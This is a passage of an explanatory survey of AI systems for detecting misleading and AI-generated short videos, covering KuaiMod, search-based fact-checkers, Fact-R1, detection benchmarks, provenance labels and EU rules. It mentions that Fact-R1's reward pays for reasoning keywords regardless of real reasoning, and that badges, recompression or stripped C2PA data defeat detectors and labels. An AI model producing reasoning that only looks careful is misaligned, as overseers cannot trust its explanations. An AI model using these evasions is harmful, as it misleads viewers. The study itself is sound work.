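Another experiment gives better evidence that account names influence the verdict. The researchers paired each video with five names drawn at random from accounts that had posted misleading videos, and with five from accounts that had posted true ones. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL.

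Both models judged a claim more favourably when it came with a name from the true set, whether or not the claim was true. The same claim appeared with both kinds of name, so differences in how hard the claims were could not explain this result.

The researchers also asked the models which names were reliable. GPT-4o chose 28.8% of the names from the true set but 2.25% of those from the misleading set. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 19.2% and 1.12%. So the models associate some names with reliability, and this affects how they judge a claim.

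To measure the effect of a badge, researchers would have to show the model the same name with and without one. Repeating the shuffling test with complete videos would also be useful, because a name might matter less when the model has more information than a single sentence.

The result is relevant to deployed systems such as ByteDance's UNIVID-Lite, which receives the uploader's nickname and profile text. Anyone can choose a nickname such as "Dr Leaf", which may make a false medical claim look more credible. ByteDance could check for this by giving the same videos different nicknames and comparing the verdicts.

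### Reviewing the videos that will be seen most

Popularity says little about whether a video is true, but it does affect how much damage a false one can do. A platform may therefore ask moderators to start with the videos that are likely to mislead the most people. A simple way to rank videos for review is:

priority = probability that the video is misleading × expected further views

Suppose a model gives one video a 90% chance of being misleading and another a 30% chance. The platform expects the first to get another 200 views and the second another 100,000. Multiplying each video's chance of being misleading by its expected views gives priorities of 180 and 30,000, so a moderator should review the second video first, even though it is less likely to be misleading.

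The calculation uses future views because moderation can't undo past ones. A video with five million views that nobody watches any more is less urgent than one with 20,000 views that is spreading quickly. If a platform waits until a video is popular, it may act too late.

The formula can miss two kinds of misleading video. The first is a video with a small but vulnerable audience, such as one giving false voting instructions for a single town. The platform can address this by adding the severity of the possible harm to the formula. The second is a video uploaded in many copies. If 500 accounts upload the same clip and each copy gets 1,000 views, the false claim gets half a million views, but no single copy ranks high. This matters for short video because Qi and colleagues found more duplication among fake videos than among real ones. Grouping near-identical clips and adding up their expected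 views would solve much of the problem.

Expected views should affect only how soon a person reviews a video. If they also affected the verdict on whether the video is true, two identical clips could receive different verdicts.

### KuaiMod: learning from what viewers dislike

Kuaishou uses audience feedback far more extensively in KuaiMod, a moderation system built on a vision-language model. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares KuaiMod to common law, where courts rely on earlier cases, because it learns from examples of violations instead of applying a detailed rulebook.

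The system deals with harmful content in general. Its four main categories are social security and law, content ethics, prohibited commercial behaviour and intellectual property. None is called misinformation, although a false claim in an advertisement might fall under commercial behaviour. The system started with 15 more specific labels and now has over 100.

#### From feedback to rules

Kuaishou collects possible violations from three groups of newly uploaded videos:

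- those with the most reports, each reported more than 30 times
- those with the highest dislike rates, all above 50%
- those with more than 2,000 plays where over 80% of the comments are negative.

The examples of acceptable content are videos that reviewers have selected as high quality, that nobody has reported and that have a dislike rate below 0.1%. Experienced annotators then decide whether each video breaks the rules and which label applies. If no label fits, a large model proposes a new one, which people review before adding it. Viewer complaints can therefore lead to new categories of violation.

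The large model also writes an explanation for each decision, and Kuaishou trains a smaller model, with seven billion parameters, on these explanations. The smaller model learns to work through a video in a fixed order:

1. It describes the frames.
2. It looks for violations in this description, the title, the on-screen text and the transcript.
3. It checks whether it can already choose a label.
4. If it is still unsure, it considers viewers' comments. The published examples include the 20 most popular.
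5. It summarises its reasons and gives a final label.

Kuaishou updates the model every day. It adds the day's most popular videos to the collection used for the update, because a violation poses a greater risk when more people see it. The system provisionally labels popular and high-quality videos as acceptable, and those with many reports, dislikes or negative comments as violations. When the model's output differs from a provisional label, a person decides which is correct.

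If the model was wrong, its answer becomes an example of what to avoid. If the model was right and the viewers were just upset, the large model explains why the video might cause discomfort but does not break the rules. A few hundred examples are enough for each update.

Human review gives honest uploaders some protection from organised complaints, because a campaign can get a true video into the collection but can't decide its label. It gives less protection against popular falsehoods. If viewers like a misleading video and the model also approves it, there is no disagreement, so this process will not send the video to a person.

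#### How well it works

KuaiMod correctly classified 92.4% of 1,000 Kuaishou test videos, 422 of which were violations. GPT-4o, without further training, reached 76.2% when it only had to decide whether a video broke the rules, and a fine-tuned version of the open model InternVL reached 82.3%. KuaiMod's precision was 97.0% and its recall 84.6%, so it wrongly flagged about 11 videos and missed about 65 violations.

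The test is easier than ordinary moderation. The violations came from videos that viewers strongly disliked or reported, the acceptable videos came from those that hardly anyone disliked, and the team kept only cases on which the annotators agreed. The models also received viewers' comments, which had helped select some of the violations. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models handle videos that viewers misjudge, such as a false health tip that viewers find helpful.

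Kuaishou also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new system and others don't. On two of its services, Nebula and Featured, Kuaishou ran KuaiMod on videos with more than five reports and stopped promoting those that KuaiMod classified as violations. On the main Kuaishou app, it used KuaiMod's verdicts to personalise recommendations. It filtered out illegal or severely harmful videos but kept some kinds of violating video available for recommendation, on the grounds that people differ in what they find harmful.

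| Service | Change in report rate (%) | Change in daily users (%) | Change in total time spent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula | −24.34 | +0.016 | −0.002 |
| Featured | −18.98 | −0.002 | +0.012 |
| Main app | Not given | +0.028 | +0.063 |

The paper puts the fall in reports at 20%. Part of this fall follows from the design of the test, because if a platform stops promoting videos that people often report, fewer people will see and report them, whether or not the videos broke any rules. To measure how much the model's judgement contributed, Kuaishou could compare KuaiMod with a simple rule that demotes the same number of frequently reported videos.

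The changes in daily users and viewing time are tiny, and two of the six are negative. A rise of 0.028% means 2,800 more people for every 10 million users. Lu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the gains could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that Kuaishou could demote these videos without losing a noticeable part of its audience.

#### What fewer reports say about truth

KuaiMod's developers treat a lower report rate as the sign of a better moderation policy. That is reasonable for offensive content, since viewers know when they are offended. It works less well for misinformation, because people who believe a false claim have no reason to report it.

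Suppose a woman posts a misleading video about herbal tea and diabetes, and a doctor posts a correction. Viewers who believe her may watch her video to the end, thank her and share it. Some may also report the doctor. If the platform promoted her video and demoted his, reports could fall and viewing time could rise while more people came to believe her false claim.

To measure the effect on misinformation, Kuaishou would have to randomly sample the videos shown to each group in the A/B test and ask fact-checkers to judge them. It could then compare how often people in each group saw a misleading video. This would also count falsehoods that nobody reported.

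### Does ranking by engagement spread misleading videos?

The same problem arises when a platform decides what to recommend. Engagement-based ranking promotes the videos that people are most likely to watch, like, share or comment on. If false videos get more engagement than true ones, the ranking will favour them, even though nobody designed it to.

FakeSV offers some evidence that likes can mislead a model. Real news videos received more likes overall, but their publishers also had more followers. When Qi and colleagues compared accounts with similar numbers of followers, the fake videos received more likes. A system that ranked videos by likes would therefore tend to place a fake above a real video from an account of similar size.

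This finding does not establish that engagement-based ranking spreads misinformation. FakeSV's fake stories come from fact-checkers, who may pay more attention to claims that are already popular, so unpopular fakes could be missing from the comparison. Likes also depend on earlier recommendations, because people can only like what they have seen. A convincing experiment would randomly assign users to a feed ranked by engagement or one ranked another way, then compare how many misleading videos each group saw. Kuaishou's A/B tests instead changed how the platform used moderation verdicts, and they did not count misleading videos.

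Comments can have opposite effects on moderation and recommendation. If a viewer writes "Fake!", a moderation model can use the comment as evidence that the video is misleading. But if the recommendation system counts every comment as engagement, the same comment helps the video reach more people. A platform could avoid this by leaving comments that question the video out of its ranking while a moderator checks the claim.

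## Can a model check a claim it was never trained on?

A vision-language model's training data end at a certain date. If a video posted today reports that an earthquake struck the middle of the Pacific yesterday, the model can't determine from its stored knowledge whether that is true. Huang and colleagues use this example to point out that logic and common sense aren't enough either, because earthquakes do happen there. The frames may show shaking but not when it happened, so the system usually has to look the claim up.

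Searching the web improves accuracy in tests, although some of the gain may come from finding fact-checks that already exist. It also creates a new kind of mistake, because a system that finds nothing may label a true report false.

### Facts that go out of date

A model's stored knowledge can also be out of date. One misleading video in Huang and colleagues' collection warns that non-stick pan coatings contain toxic substances that build up in the body. According to the researchers, this used to be true, but newer materials have solved the problem. Alibaba's Qwen models lacked this newer information and failed to identify the video as misleading. They made a similar mistake with a claim that people can't reuse PET plastic bottles because heat releases plasticisers.

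The eight models in that study had an average belief score of 64.3 out of 100 on misleading health videos, but only 33.7 on misleading videos about chemicals, appliances and materials. The researchers think the models' training data included many of the health rumours, whereas claims about other products were often too recent or had changed.

Searching doesn't automatically fix this, because the results may include articles from before the change. The system has to compare the date of each source with the date of the claim. A warning that was accurate when somebody uploaded the video can become misleading later.

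### Looking up a claim, step by step

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, describe a detector that combines analysis of the video with a web search. It uses GPT-4o and works as follows:

1. Choose frames. Software measures how similar each frame and its on-screen text are to the next, and selects about eight frames around the points where this similarity changes most.
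2. Extract the claim. GPT-4o receives the frames, title, description and transcript, and works out what needs checking.
3. Search. GPT-4o writes queries, a second prompt makes them more specific, and the search engine DuckDuckGo returns up to five snippets for each.
4. Compare the sources with the claim, and search again if they are not enough.
5. Decide. GPT-4o estimates the probability that the video is fake. A separate GPT-4o prompt makes its own estimate without searching, by looking for contradictions and signs of manipulation. A small neural network, the judge, combines both estimates with the text and frames and answers "real" or "fake".

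A satire notice that appears for one second changes the on-screen text abruptly, so this way of choosing frames is more likely to catch it than sampling at even intervals.

Frames can also improve the search. One test video presented a human dancer as a Chinese-made robot. With the frames, GPT-4o recognized that the dancer looked human, searched for details such as a 499-yuan ticket and a four-hour queue, and found sources reporting that people had performed the dance. Without the frames, it searched for Chinese dancing robots in general, found that they exist, and labeled the video real.

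Other systems differ in when and where they search. FakeAgent, the detector that Zeng and colleagues developed alongside WildFakeBench, searches established media and Wikipedia only if its confidence in its reasoning is too low. This saves searches, but a model confident in an outdated fact, such as the danger of non-stick pans, would not look it up. The search tool in *FactGuard* (2026) collects titles and snippets instead of full pages, and excludes social media.

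### What the search adds

Luo and colleagues built a detector that reached 85.6% accuracy on FakeSV and 86.6% on FakeTT. Accuracy fell by 5.7 and 6.4 points without the component that searches the web, and by 2.9 and 4.4 points without the component that analyses only the video.

The search component was much less accurate by itself. The paper's breakdown of verdicts implies that it caught 85 of the 99 fake videos in FakeTT's test set but also called 101 of the 200 real ones fake, an accuracy of 62%. Its accuracy on FakeSV was 66%. The judge corrected many of these mistakes, but it had been trained on labelled videos from the same collection. Since detectors usually lose accuracy on unfamiliar collections, the 86% is not a good estimate of how well the system would check a new kind of claim.

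The researchers allowed only search results published before the date of the fact-check, to keep later fact-checks from revealing the answer. This excludes the fact-check itself but not an earlier debunking by another outlet. GPT-4o may also have learned the answers in training.

In *MiniVer-V*, Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) measured the value of outside evidence more directly. They collected 195 short videos, mostly from Douyin and the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, and wrote down the main claim of each. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient" (the available evidence can't settle the claim). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received descriptions of the frames, parts of the transcript and web search results.

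Without the web results, the average F1 score for the three verdicts fell from 46.9% to 27.3%. Claude found 134 of the 195 claims consistent with the videos but mostly couldn't tell whether they were true, answering "insufficient" for 153. Removing the frames and transcript instead of the web results made no significant difference. The videos still mattered, because a person had already watched them to write the claims.

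The risk of leakage is greater in this test. One of the two searches for each video added words such as "fact check" to the claim, and the researchers neither filtered out fact-checking articles nor limited results by date. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from articles that state the verdict. Finding such an article does not show that a model can check a claim nobody has examined yet.

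### Looking for evidence inside the video

Some systems described as "evidence-seeking" never search the web. *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, an agent that decides step by step which parts of a video to examine. The system divides the video into at most ten segments. For each segment, the agent can open the on-screen text, the transcript or one of two sets of frames, with a limit of 24 items for the whole video. When the agent stops, a smaller model labels the video "Fake" or "Real" based on the opened items and the video's description.

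SIEVE opened fewer than eight items per video on average and reached 92.6% accuracy on FakeSV and 91.6% on FakeTT. With the description alone, accuracy was 77.1% and 66.2%. Choosing evidence improved accuracy only slightly over a version trained on all the text and up to 24 frames, which scored 92.3% and 89.6%. The differences were two videos on FakeSV and six on FakeTT.

A fact-check can still leak into such a test through the video itself. In one of the paper's examples, a post claims that a woman breastfed a cat on a plane, and on-screen text in the same clip says it was "a staging shot in a studio". The instructions for producing SIEVE's training examples list "explicit debunk text" among the things to look for. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-R1*, warn that some fake videos in earlier collections carry fact-checkers' watermarks or logos. An uploader who wants to deceive people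 would not include such text or marks. Retesting SIEVE without these videos would show how much of its accuracy depends on them.

*CEVA* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also relies on the video alone. Its detector selects 12 of up to 32 frames. Six closely match the title and other text about the video. Because frames that fit the claim perfectly may only repeat it, the detector also picks six that match some of these texts much better than others. One video presented footage of a police drill at West Lake in China as a real arrest. Less prominent frames showed people filming at close range and barriers holding back onlookers. When the detector included such frames and descriptions of them, its estimated probability that the video was fake rose from 0.39 to 0.84.

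CEVA scored 88.0% on FakeSV and 86.7% on FakeTT, with no event appearing in both the training and test sets. With everything else unchanged, selecting frames by its method instead of at even intervals raised the FakeSV score by 0.6 points. The published recall figures suggest that this is a difference of four videos out of 657. CEVA missed a fake in which someone had changed a name in the claim about an explosion. The clip was a single continuous shot with no visible contradiction, and the researchers conclude that the system would have needed information from outside the frames.

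### Fact-R1: training a model to reason

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the model's reasoning instead of giving it a search engine. Their model, Fact-R1, receives a video's title, transcript and eight frames, and writes a chain of reasoning before answering.

For training and testing, the team built FakeVV from about 100,000 news videos published by the BBC, the Guardian, CNN and the *New York Times*. GPT-4o created the fakes by changing one person, place, event or organisation in the title. In one example, a tourist boat that capsized in the Red Sea became one that capsized in the Mediterranean. The training had three stages:

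1. Fact-R1 learned to imitate 85,000 chains of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The team kept only those that gave the right label and, for fakes, identified the changed detail.
2. It learned from 5,000 pairs of answers, each containing one that people preferred and one with a fault such as an invented detail.
3. It wrote several answers for each video, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

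Fact-R1 scored 81.2% on 2,000 FakeVV test items from 2025, and GPT-4o scored 56.0%. Zhao and colleagues later tested GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, which scored 67.8%.

A good score doesn't mean that Fact-R1 can verify new facts, even though the test videos are all newer than the training videos. In two of the published examples, it found the clue in the clip: the word "Chancellor" in the soundtrack and the name "Trump" on screen. If neither the footage nor the soundtrack of the boat accident identifies the sea, the model can't work out which sea it was by reasoning longer. Nobody had published FakeVV's fakes before, so no earlier fact-check can give away the answer, but a system with web access could find the original headline.

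| System | Evidence it uses | Searches the web? | FakeSV accuracy (%) | FakeTT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-R1, 2025 | Title, transcript, frames | No | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| SIEVE, July 2026 | Description, on-screen text, transcript, frames | No | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| Luo and colleagues, September 2026 | Title, description, transcript, on-screen text, frames, web pages | Yes | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| CEVA, November 2026 | Title, on-screen text, frames, descriptions generated from them | No | 88.0 | 86.7 |

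CEVA's scores come from a different split of the videos, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. The only system that searches the web did worse than SIEVE, but the models may already know the old stories in these collections, so this result doesn't show that searching is useless. A better test would use events from after the models' training and limit searches to web pages that were online when the video appeared.

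### When the evidence is not enough

A careful fact-checker sometimes has to answer "cannot determine". Luo and colleagues count this answer as an error when they evaluate general models, while their own detector always answers "real" or "fake". One search-based system in their comparison scored 33% on FakeSV, well below random guessing, probably because it often gave no definite answer. But one sentence in the paper suggests that accuracy covers only definite answers, so it is unclear how much the rule affected the results.

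The same problem affected OpenAI's o3 in the study by Huang and colleagues. When given frames and transcript, o3 scored 35.2, the lowest of the eight models, largely because it avoided saying that true videos were correct. A neutral rating earns no points in the belief score, even when the evidence doesn't support a firmer one.

Whether a system should abstain depends on what abstaining costs. Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The model should therefore abstain when:

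1 − *p* > *c*

If a test penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer, a model should always guess, even at 51% confidence. If the penalty for abstaining is one-fifth of that for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. Abstaining still needs some penalty, because otherwise a system could avoid being penalized by never deciding anything. On a platform, abstaining takes up a moderator's time, and the video may do harm while it waits. A misleading video that stays in the feed after a "cannot determine" is still a missed video. Tests should therefore report how many videos a system decided and how often those decisions were right.

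Chen and colleagues built abstention into their method. Claude ranks the evidence by relevance, adds one item at a time from a pool of up to ten, and checks after each whether it could reach a verdict with at least 80% confidence. If the pool runs out first, the system answers "insufficient". The published rates imply these results:

| Correct verdict | System: supported | System: refuted | System: insufficient |
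|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 66 | 8 | 23 |
| Refuted | 7 | 17 | 15 |
| Insufficient | 30 | 6 | 23 |

With the full method, Claude recognised 23 of the 59 claims that the evidence couldn't settle, compared with only three when it chose its evidence and gave a verdict in a single step. It gave a definite verdict on the other 36, more than twice the number of times it confused a supported claim with a refuted one. If a platform removed every video that Claude called refuted, only 17 of the 31 removals would be correct. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better with the same method, with an average F1 of 55.9% compared with Claude's 51.0%.

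### Does the explanation give the real reason?

A written explanation helps a moderator or uploader only if it reflects why the system reached its verdict. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write their system's explanations and to rate them. The explanations scored 4.90 out of 5 for soundness and 4.87 for persuasiveness. None of the five criteria measured whether an explanation gave the actual reason for the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings do not show that it did.

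Other results suggest that the explanation often did not support the verdict. The explanation consists of the reasoning from the two GPT-4o components, but the judge makes the decision. The judge contradicted both components in 104 of 542 FakeSV test videos and 62 of 299 FakeTT ones. A moderator could therefore see a video labelled "fake" with two arguments that it is real. In 121 of these 166 cases, the judge was right and the explanation was wrong.

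FakeVV allows a stricter test because the altered detail is known. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, checked whether each chain of reasoning identified that detail. But Zhang and colleagues included only fakes that the model being tested had labelled correctly, so the results don't cover its explanations for mistaken verdicts. They also show cases in which Fact-R1 gave the right verdict but identified the wrong detail as altered.

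Fact-R1's training may even make weak reasoning sound more careful. The reward for an answer about a fake video is:

reward = 0.7 × correct label + 0.1 × correct format + 0.1 × reasoning keywords + 0.1 × correct altered detail

The keywords include "First", "However" and "In conclusion", so the model gets as much reward for using such words as for finding the altered detail. Leaving out the keyword reward lowered accuracy on FakeVV by 2.6 points, which suggests that the reward helped the model reach the right label. But the word "However" in the model's output is not evidence that it considered an objection.

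SIEVE offers a more limited kind of transparency. Its final model receives only the description and the items that the agent opened, so a moderator can see all of the model's input. Researchers could find out which items mattered by removing one at a time and checking whether the verdict changes.

### The first hours of an event

False videos can appear within hours of an event, as they did after the Nepal floods. A search at that point may find little about a clip, true or false, because reliable sources may not have had time to report on it.

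None of these tests follows a story from its first hour, but two mistakes by the detector of Luo and colleagues show what could go wrong. One video truthfully reported that a steel rod had pierced a man who fell at a construction site. The search found no matching news from credible sources, so the system treated the report as doubtful and called it fake. The researchers suggest that local outlets may have used different words, that there may have been little coverage in English, or that the date limit excluded relevant pages. The system also rejected a real video of US President Joe Biden, partly because it found no coverage of the incidents on 29 February 2024 and partly because GPT-4o wrongly treated that date as nonexistent.

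How much a lack of coverage means depends on how likely a true report is to have coverage by then. Suppose that a claim initially has a 50% chance of being false, and that reliable sources never confirm false claims. If *m* is the chance that a true report still has no coverage, finding none changes the probability that the claim is false to:

1 / (1 + *m*)

With invented values for *m*, the results are:

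| Situation | True reports without coverage (%) | Probability that the claim is false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Major disaster, after one hour | 90 | 53 |
| Major disaster, after two days | 5 | 95 |
| Local accident, after two days | 60 | 63 |

A search that finds nothing within an hour of a reported event is almost no evidence against the report. After two days, it is strong evidence against a major disaster but still weak evidence against a local accident. FactGuard's search tool excludes social media, which keeps out rumours but also removes the eyewitness posts that may be the only early evidence.

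A platform could record such a claim as unconfirmed and search again as coverage appears. Researchers could test this by saving the search results available one hour, six hours and a day after each upload and comparing the system's verdicts. This would also measure how many true reports the system wrongly rejects before news outlets cover them.

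## What changes when the video itself is AI-generated?

Footage is weaker evidence of an event now that people can generate a realistic clip from a written description. This is a problem when a search finds no coverage of the event, because the footage may then look like the best evidence that it happened. A generated clip can match its caption closely, and a fact-checker has no older original to find. In tests from 2026, leading general models missed many generated clips. Even a correct answer about whether a clip is generated doesn't establish whether its message is false.

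### Synthetic and false are separate questions

| | The message is true | The message is false |
|---|---|---|
| A camera recorded the pictures | A witness films a flood in Nepal and posts the clip with the right date | Someone posts footage of a war and calls it a fireworks show |
| AI generated the pictures | A report of a real landslide uses a generated clip as an illustration | A generated clip shows an explosion that never happened, and the caption reports it as news |

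A misinformation policy has to sort videos by the columns of this table, but a detector of generated video sorts them only by row. A platform that removed everything in the bottom row would take down the truthful landslide report and leave up the misleading war footage.

Generated pictures of a true event can mislead. Viewers who don't know the landslide clip is an illustration may believe somebody filmed it, or that the damage looked the way the clip shows it. If a report of a minor earthquake comes with a generated tsunami, viewers will get a false idea of what happened even if every word is true. A visible label could prevent some of these mistakes without anyone having to rule that the report is false.

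### Why checks for edits and mismatches get weaker

Luo, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis*, distinguish "cheap fakes", which people assemble mostly from existing footage, from "pure synthesis", where a model generates all the pictures. Because the footage already exists, a cheap fake may contain the mismatches that consistency checks look for. In pure synthesis, the model produces pictures to match an existing story, so there may be no splice to detect and no conflict between the caption and the scene.

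The team measured the divergence between each video's text and its frames with CLIP, a model that turns text and pictures into comparable lists of numbers. The average divergence was 0.056 for real news, 0.060 for cheap fakes and 0.057 for generated videos of invented events. These averages are so close that the mismatch was a weak clue even for cheap fakes. The full distributions differed more clearly. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), cheap fakes were 0.265 away from real news and the generated videos only 0.114.

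#### The dataset and the results

To test detectors, the researchers took real and fake videos from FakeSV, the Chinese test set, and made a generated counterpart for each. GPT-4o wrote a scene description, and the video generator Hunyuan Video turned it into a five-second clip. The researchers left the original text unchanged.

| Text | Pictures | Correct label | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Original footage | Real | 1,687 |
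| False | Existing footage | Cheap fake | 1,631 |
| False | Generated to match the text | Pure synthesis | 1,631 |
| True | Generated, with an exaggerated or misplaced scene | Pure synthesis | 1,687 |

Because every text appears with both original and generated pictures, a detector can't identify the generated videos from the words alone. Half the videos are entirely generated, so a program that labeled every video that way would score 50%.

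| Detector | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no further training | 31.2 |
| Fact-R1, as released | 60.3 |
| CoRAG, GPT-4o with web search | 66.9 |
| SV-FEND, retrained on this dataset | 71.8 |
| ExMRD, retrained on this dataset | 72.6 |
| R-T2V, the team's own method | 84.8 |

GPT-4o flagged nearly all the AI-generated clips in WildFakeBench, but that score did not account for real videos flagged by mistake. Searching the web helped, but it is limited when a video shows an invented local event, because there is no record to find.

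R-T2V is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model. It was trained on explanations that GPT-4o wrote after receiving the correct label. Before answering, it checks three points about the message, such as whether the event is plausible, and four about the pictures, such as whether they show impossible physics or unnatural hands.

R-T2V leads ExMRD by 12 points overall, but its accuracy differs sharply by class. The published rates imply that it recognised 331 of the 332 generated videos in the test. Of the 332 videos made from existing footage, it classified only 232 (70%) correctly, mostly because it confused real news with cheap fakes. It is therefore very good at spotting this dataset's generated pictures but much less good at the older problem of judging a caption over real footage. It also gives a generated video of a landslide the same label whether or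 not the landslide happened, so the label doesn't show which column of the first table the video belongs in.

The near-perfect result may partly reflect how the team built the dataset. All the generated clips last five seconds, while FakeSV's originals average about 40. The model receives 16 frames from each video, so a generated clip's frames are much closer together in time, and the model could learn to use that difference. When the researchers regenerated some of the videos with five other generators, R-T2V still recognised 287 of 307, though only 77% of those from OpenAI's Sora, so it probably didn't learn only the quirks of Hunyuan Video. But if the new clips were also short, their length could still have helped, and a test containing only generated videos can't measure false alarms. On FakeTT, the English collection, R-T2V's accuracy was 49%, compared with 59% for the same model before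 fine-tuning.

### Can current general models recognise generated video?

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested general models in June and July 2026. They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave nine video generators the first frame of each clip and a description of the scene, and the generators produced 16,056 continuations. This imitates someone who starts with a news photograph and invents what happened next.

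The researchers removed the sound and saved every clip with the same compression method, so that file format would not reveal which clips were real. Each model received 16 small frames and had to answer "real" or "fake". Twenty people also judged the clips. They could answer "uncertain" as well, and did so about 6% of the time.

| | Generated clips taken for real (%) | Real clips called generated (%) |
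|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 81.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6 | 0.8 |
| Human reviewers | 33.9 | 22.8 |

Gemini did best among the models, but it missed nearly half of the generated clips and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real ones. GPT-5.5 almost never flagged a real clip because it called nearly everything real. When asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead, it scored a random generated clip above a random real one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores therefore contained some information missing from its verdicts, which a platform could use by choosing its own threshold.

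Detection can depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the video. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, detected 85% of generated clips when prompted for only a verdict, but 5.5% when prompted to rate five aspects of the clip first. Accuracy also depends on which generator made the clips. Gemini's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on real and generated clips, was 74.5% when the generated clips came from LTX, an open generator, and 54.3% when they came from Seedance 2.0, a commercial one.

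Other tests in 2026 gave similarly poor results. In *MOZAIC* (2026), which includes partly altered videos with sound, the Gemini models' best balanced accuracy was about 69%. On real footage with an artificially converted voice, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 55%. Giving the models more frames did not help. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used clips of a single person speaking in public. People correctly identified 52.6% of the generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones, and specialised deepfake detectors did little better than chance.

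#### Shortcuts and damaged copies

Liang and colleagues also found that Skyra, a vision-language model fine-tuned to detect generated video, relied heavily on timestamps. In its training data, 53% of the generated samples ended at exactly 5.00 seconds, compared with 4% of the real ones. One version of Skyra caught 34% of the clips from the generator Wan2.2 when their lengths varied, but 96% when all were about five seconds long. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's advantage on clips of exactly five seconds shrank from 49 percentage points to 1.5 across eight generators.

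Copies on social media are often smaller and more compressed than the original. Liang and colleagues imitated such copies by recompressing clips, halving their width and height, reducing them to eight frames a second and adding an imitation news badge. Together, these changes cut the fine-tuned models' average detection rate from 46.0% to 1.4%. Adding only the badge to recompressed clips lowered the rate from 29.9% to 14.0%, although the scene itself was unchanged. People who want a generated clip to pass as news have good reason to add such a badge.

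### Provenance data and watermarks

A platform doesn't have to guess from the images whether a video is AI-generated if the file comes with a record of how it was made. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attaches a signed record of a file's origin and later changes. The signature lets a platform check that nobody has altered the record. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself that software can read and viewers don't notice.

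| Signal | When somebody strips it | When nobody added it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance data | Editing or re-uploading can remove the record, and a screen recording creates a new file without it | The platform learns nothing about the video's origin |
| Invisible watermark | It is harder to remove than attached data, but heavy editing may damage it | The reader finds nothing, as it would in camera footage |
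| Uploader's own label | A copy on another service may lose it | The platform has to rely on other signals |
| Detection model | There is no record to strip, but compression can hide the visual clues | The model can still judge the pictures, with the error rates described above |

TikTok (2025) acknowledged that labels may disappear when people edit or re-upload content elsewhere. It therefore announced invisible watermarks for videos made with its own AI tools and for uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. Only TikTok can read these watermarks, which makes them harder for others to remove but also means YouTube can't use them to recognise a clip copied from TikTok.

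Provenance data works only if both the company behind the generator and the platform that distributes the video use the standard, as The Business of Fashion reported when TikTok adopted the system in 2024. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that doesn't use it. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a camera filmed the scene, especially since many honest videos have no record either.

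Even an intact record can't show whether a video's message is true, because it describes only the file. A staged vaccine video could carry valid data from the camera that filmed it. The record is more useful for catching false dates. If the clip of the earlier Nepal flood still had a signed filming date, the platform could compare that date with the caption "this morning".

### What TikTok and YouTube label

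In November 2025, TikTok said it had helped label over 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated. By July 2026 the total was over 3 billion pieces of content, according to C2PA (2026), whose steering committee TikTok joined that month. If both figures count the same thing, TikTok added roughly 7 million labels a day in between. The total combines Content Credentials, watermarks and labels that creators applied themselves. It doesn't show how many AI-generated videos TikTok missed or how many labels were wrong. It can also include videos that aren't misleading, such as obvious AI cartoons.

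YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI content since 2024. It announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that from May 2026 it would also label videos itself if its systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use" that the creator hasn't disclosed. On Shorts, the label appears on top of the video. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content, viewers have to open the description to find the disclosure.

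Creators who think YouTube has mislabeled a video can change the disclosure in their account settings. A witness can quickly correct a label on authentic footage this way, but a dishonest uploader can use the same setting to remove an accurate label. The label is permanent if the video comes from YouTube's own AI tools or if its C2PA data identify it as fully generated. Removing the C2PA data before upload could therefore let the uploader switch off a label that would otherwise be permanent.

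A label alone does not affect how YouTube recommends a video or whether it can earn money. This suits the truthful landslide report, which needs an explanation rather than a penalty. For the invented explosion, YouTube would have to apply its misinformation rules separately.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that it divides the work between two groups:

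- Providers, such as the company behind a video generator, must mark its output in a form that machines can read and detect. For generators already on the market before 2 August, this duty began on 2 December 2026.
- Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, must tell viewers about a deepfake no later than when they first see it. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools.

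The law defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission's guidelines extend "existing" to things that could plausibly exist, so an invented flood in a realistic town can count as a deepfake. Evidently satirical or artistic works need only a less intrusive disclosure.

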